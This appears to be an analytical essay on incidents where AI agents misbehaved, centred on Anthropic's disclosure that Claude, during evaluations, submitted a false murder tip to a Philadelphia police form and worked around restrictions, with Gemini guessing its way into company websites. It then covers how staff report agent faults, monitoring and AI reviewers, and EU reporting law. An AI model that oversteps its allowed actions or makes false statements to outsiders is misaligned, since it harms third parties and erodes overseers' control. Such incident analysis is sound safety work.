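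Anthropic gave less detail about the other cases, some of which involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. It said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it didn't name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders can't ask the organizations whether they agree with the company's account. The public could compare two accounts of the Philadelphia case because the police issued their own statement.

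Anthropic's disclosure attributed most of the actions to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That doesn't explain the police tip, because nothing stood in the model's way. In that case, Anthropic thought the model "appears to have only been producing example content" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Fortune's article about the tip mentions only persistence, so its readers may have concluded that the model just needs to learn to stop at restrictions, when it also needs to recognize that real people will read pretend testimony it writes on a real police website.

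The instructions were partly to blame. They told the model never to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive," but they didn't forbid submitting forms. Novaknown's title suggests instead that the model broke the rule, since a false murder tip is plainly destructive. Either way, the model had to decide which forms were harmless.

According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), Anthropic thought clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. But the company pointed out that people give models vague tasks every day, so it also relies on training and classifiers. This is sensible because an operator can't list every act a decent person would know to avoid.

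Anthropic said the cases it had found so far "had minimal real-world impact." That seems right for the tip, but only because it happened to go to spam, not because a company safeguard stopped it. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted time on a sighting that never happened, with no witness to call back. The police found no sign of a breach, but said this didn't make it less serious that an AI system had posed as a person with knowledge of a homicide. They added that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families." They didn't say publicly which case the tip concerned, and nobody has reported whether the victim's relatives know about it or how they reacted.

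The police statement called for stronger safeguards, and Anthropic responded mainly with technical changes. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. It moved some evaluations offline, stopped others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. It also began changing how it trains its models, but acknowledged that training alone wasn't yet enough.

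Turning off the internet is the strongest of these measures because, like separating Lemkin's test and live databases, it works regardless of what the model does. It doesn't protect anyone from agents that need the internet for their work, including those that customers run. Anthropic also built tools that blocked every case in the report when the company tested them. This test was necessary but easy, because the company already knew what the tools had to catch. It is unknown whether they would catch a new kind of false statement. Anthropic also said that its view of why the models acted as they did "may change with further analysis."

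### Why a low count can mean silence

In this case, no employee or customer was present to report the model's behavior. When agents work alongside people, an operator relies on those people to report problems and can easily misjudge how often they do.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, compared drug errors on eight units in two hospitals. Units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork more highly had more detected errors, the opposite of what she had expected. The highest rate of detected errors was about ten times the lowest.

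Edmondson attributed the higher error counts on better-led units to staff being more willing to discuss errors, rather than making more of them. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, visited the units and found that staff on some talked openly about mistakes, while nurses on others feared blame and kept quiet. His impressions closely matched the error rates. Besides counting the errors nurses chose to report, investigators reviewed patients' charts and asked staff about problems, yet they apparently still found fewer errors where people were afraid. The study covered only eight units and can't prove that leadership caused the openness, but it gives managers good reason to distrust a low error count.

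The number of reports a manager sees is the number of mistakes an agent makes multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose one team's agent makes 20 mistakes a month and staff report 70 percent of them, while another team's agent makes 40 and staff report 10 percent. The manager sees 14 reports from the first team and 4 from the second, and may wrongly conclude that the second team's agent is safer.

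An audit can expose underreporting. Suppose an auditor rechecks a random quarter of the second team's work and finds ten mistakes, only one of which staff had reported. Staff are then probably reporting about 10 percent of mistakes, so the team's four reports suggest about 40 mistakes in total. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single reported mistake. It will also be too low if the auditor misses the same subtle errors as the staff.

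Ranking AI companies by the number of incidents they announce would favor those that search less or disclose less. Anthropic's disclosure produced headlines about a false murder tip. Bot Mutiny cites a report in The Verge that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google didn't disclose this until The Wall Street Journal approached it. Google said that the model stopped each time. Critics can fault Anthropic for the delay, but it deserves some credit for looking for incidents.

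### What workers do when an AI makes mistakes

There is very little direct evidence on how often workers report an AI agent's faults, or why. The most relevant figure comes from a 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time US employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer and colleagues reported that 40 percent had received workslop in the previous month. Of those, 34 percent said they told teammates or managers about it.

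This suggests many people stay quiet, but the survey was about poor work a colleague had passed on, so reporting it meant criticizing that colleague. Reporting an agent that acts on its own may be easier. The survey also relied on people's memories, and some of the researchers work for BetterUp, which sells coaching to companies.

Another survey suggests why people might not report an AI's errors. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among those who used AI at work, 57 percent said they had hidden their use of it or presented its output as their own, and 56 percent said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. These figures don't measure how many people hid an AI's errors, but someone who hides that she used an AI can't report its error without revealing that she used it.

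Nurses in Edmondson's study risked blame for their own mistakes. An agent's colleague has less to fear if she only saw it do something strange, but more if she approved the result. People may also hold back because a manager championed the agent, because they don't want to seem hostile to new technology, or because they assume someone else is dealing with it. Blaming the AI could make people more willing to report, but it could also produce reports that leave out who gave the agent its task. These are plausible guesses, which a company could test by having an agent make the same harmless mistakes in different teams and counting the reports. The company would first need to tell staff that such tests take place.

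Some of Team Agent's users simply ignored it or moved their conversations elsewhere, and neither reaction would appear in a count of reported faults.

### Where a report can go

One proposal is for companies to create a "robot relations" function, a counterpart to the employee relations staff who handle complaints between people. Employees would have one place to report an agent, whether it had lost a file or insulted somebody. The employee whom Claudius accused of unprofessional conduct could have responded there.

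If calling an agent an employee can shift blame onto it, an office name that likens disputes with agents to quarrels between colleagues might do the same. "Agent faults" would be duller but probably better. Whatever its name, the office needs access to the agent's logs and the authority to pause the agent. A human owner should then tell the person who reported the fault what happened.

A report should ask only what the agent did, when, whether it is still running and who else may be affected. It shouldn't ask for the cause, which the person reporting usually can't know. The agent being reported shouldn't handle the report. The company also needs a contact that outsiders can reach. Shambaugh had no address to write to, and the Philadelphia police could not have known whom to contact even if they had read the tip.

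Aviation has a tested way to reduce the fear of blame. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the reporters' names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. A company could likewise promise not to discipline an employee who approved an agent's mistake and promptly reported it. The promise shouldn't cover deliberate harm, which the FAA's waiver also excludes.

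Public databases help operators learn from failures elsewhere. The AI Incident Database, which lists the attack on Shambaugh, accepts submissions from anyone, which editors then review. The OECD's monitor, which has an entry for Yue's lost emails, draws mainly on news stories. These databases can't show how common a failure is, because most people's lost emails don't get into the news the way those of Yue, a Meta director, did. Reports can also contain confidential information, so an employee should normally report a failure to her own company first.

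### What European law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act gives companies some reporting duties, but few cover the kind of behavior described here. Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines since August 2026.

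The Act defines a serious incident narrowly, as death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A false tip that went straight to spam would probably not qualify, even if the model had sent it to the police in Paris.

Other duties apply only to "high-risk" uses, which include AI systems used to hire or evaluate workers, or to assign them tasks based on their behavior. Employers who use such a system will have to monitor it, tell staff about it in advance, and report serious incidents to its provider and the authorities. Providers will normally have 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed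 to postpone them until December 2, 2027. Many office agents, such as one that only writes code, would not count as high-risk.

Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It generally requires organizations with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days, and give feedback within three months. But the protection is for reports of illegal conduct, and an agent that messages a colleague rudely or makes up a source usually breaks no law.

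Data protection law may be more useful in practice. If an agent exposes or deletes customers' personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires the employer to notify the authorities within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This duty already applies, whether or not an AI caused the breach.

All of these deadlines start when the organization learns of the problem. A 72-hour limit would have shortened the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police, but a 15-day limit would not have. Neither would have affected the 72 days before the company found the tip. A rule that only sets a deadline after discovery can discourage companies from searching, because they only have to report what they find. To shorten the longer delay, a law would have to require companies to keep logs and check them regularly. The AI Act includes logging and monitoring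 duties for high-risk systems, but lawmakers agreed to postpone these and other duties.

### The cost of too many reports

Encouraging people to report everything has drawbacks too. Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's software flagged would have taken a person more than 150,000 hours, or about 77 people working full time for a year. Understandably, the company used Claude as the reviewer. But the managing agent in Anthropic's office shop shared many of the weaknesses of the agent it supervised, so people should recheck a random sample of what an AI reviewer dismisses.

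A company with an ordinary number of agents has a smaller version of this problem. Suppose each report costs $15 in staff time and a useful one prevents $500 of damage. Reporting is then worthwhile if more than 3 percent of reports are useful, which is a strong argument for tolerating false alarms. But this calculation leaves out the delays that false alarms cause. If each report takes ten minutes to handle, 200 reports a week take 33 hours, most of one person's working week, and a serious report may wait behind dozens of complaints about emojis. Staff who hear nothing back will probably stop reporting.

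People could quickly report minor faults, such as a wrong answer or a needless interruption, by pressing a button beside the agent's message, and someone could review the totals weekly. A fault is serious, and should go to a person at once, if it can't be undone, affects people outside the company, or includes a false statement about what the agent did. The false tip would qualify at least because it affected people outside the company, however harmless it looked.

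The Philadelphia police face the same tradeoff with their tip line. They want anyone who knows something to write in, so the form accepts anonymous tips, and some filtering keeps junk from detectives. Officials haven't explained why the model's tip went to spam. A stricter filter would stop more machine-written tips but might also discard a short, anonymous message from a frightened witness.
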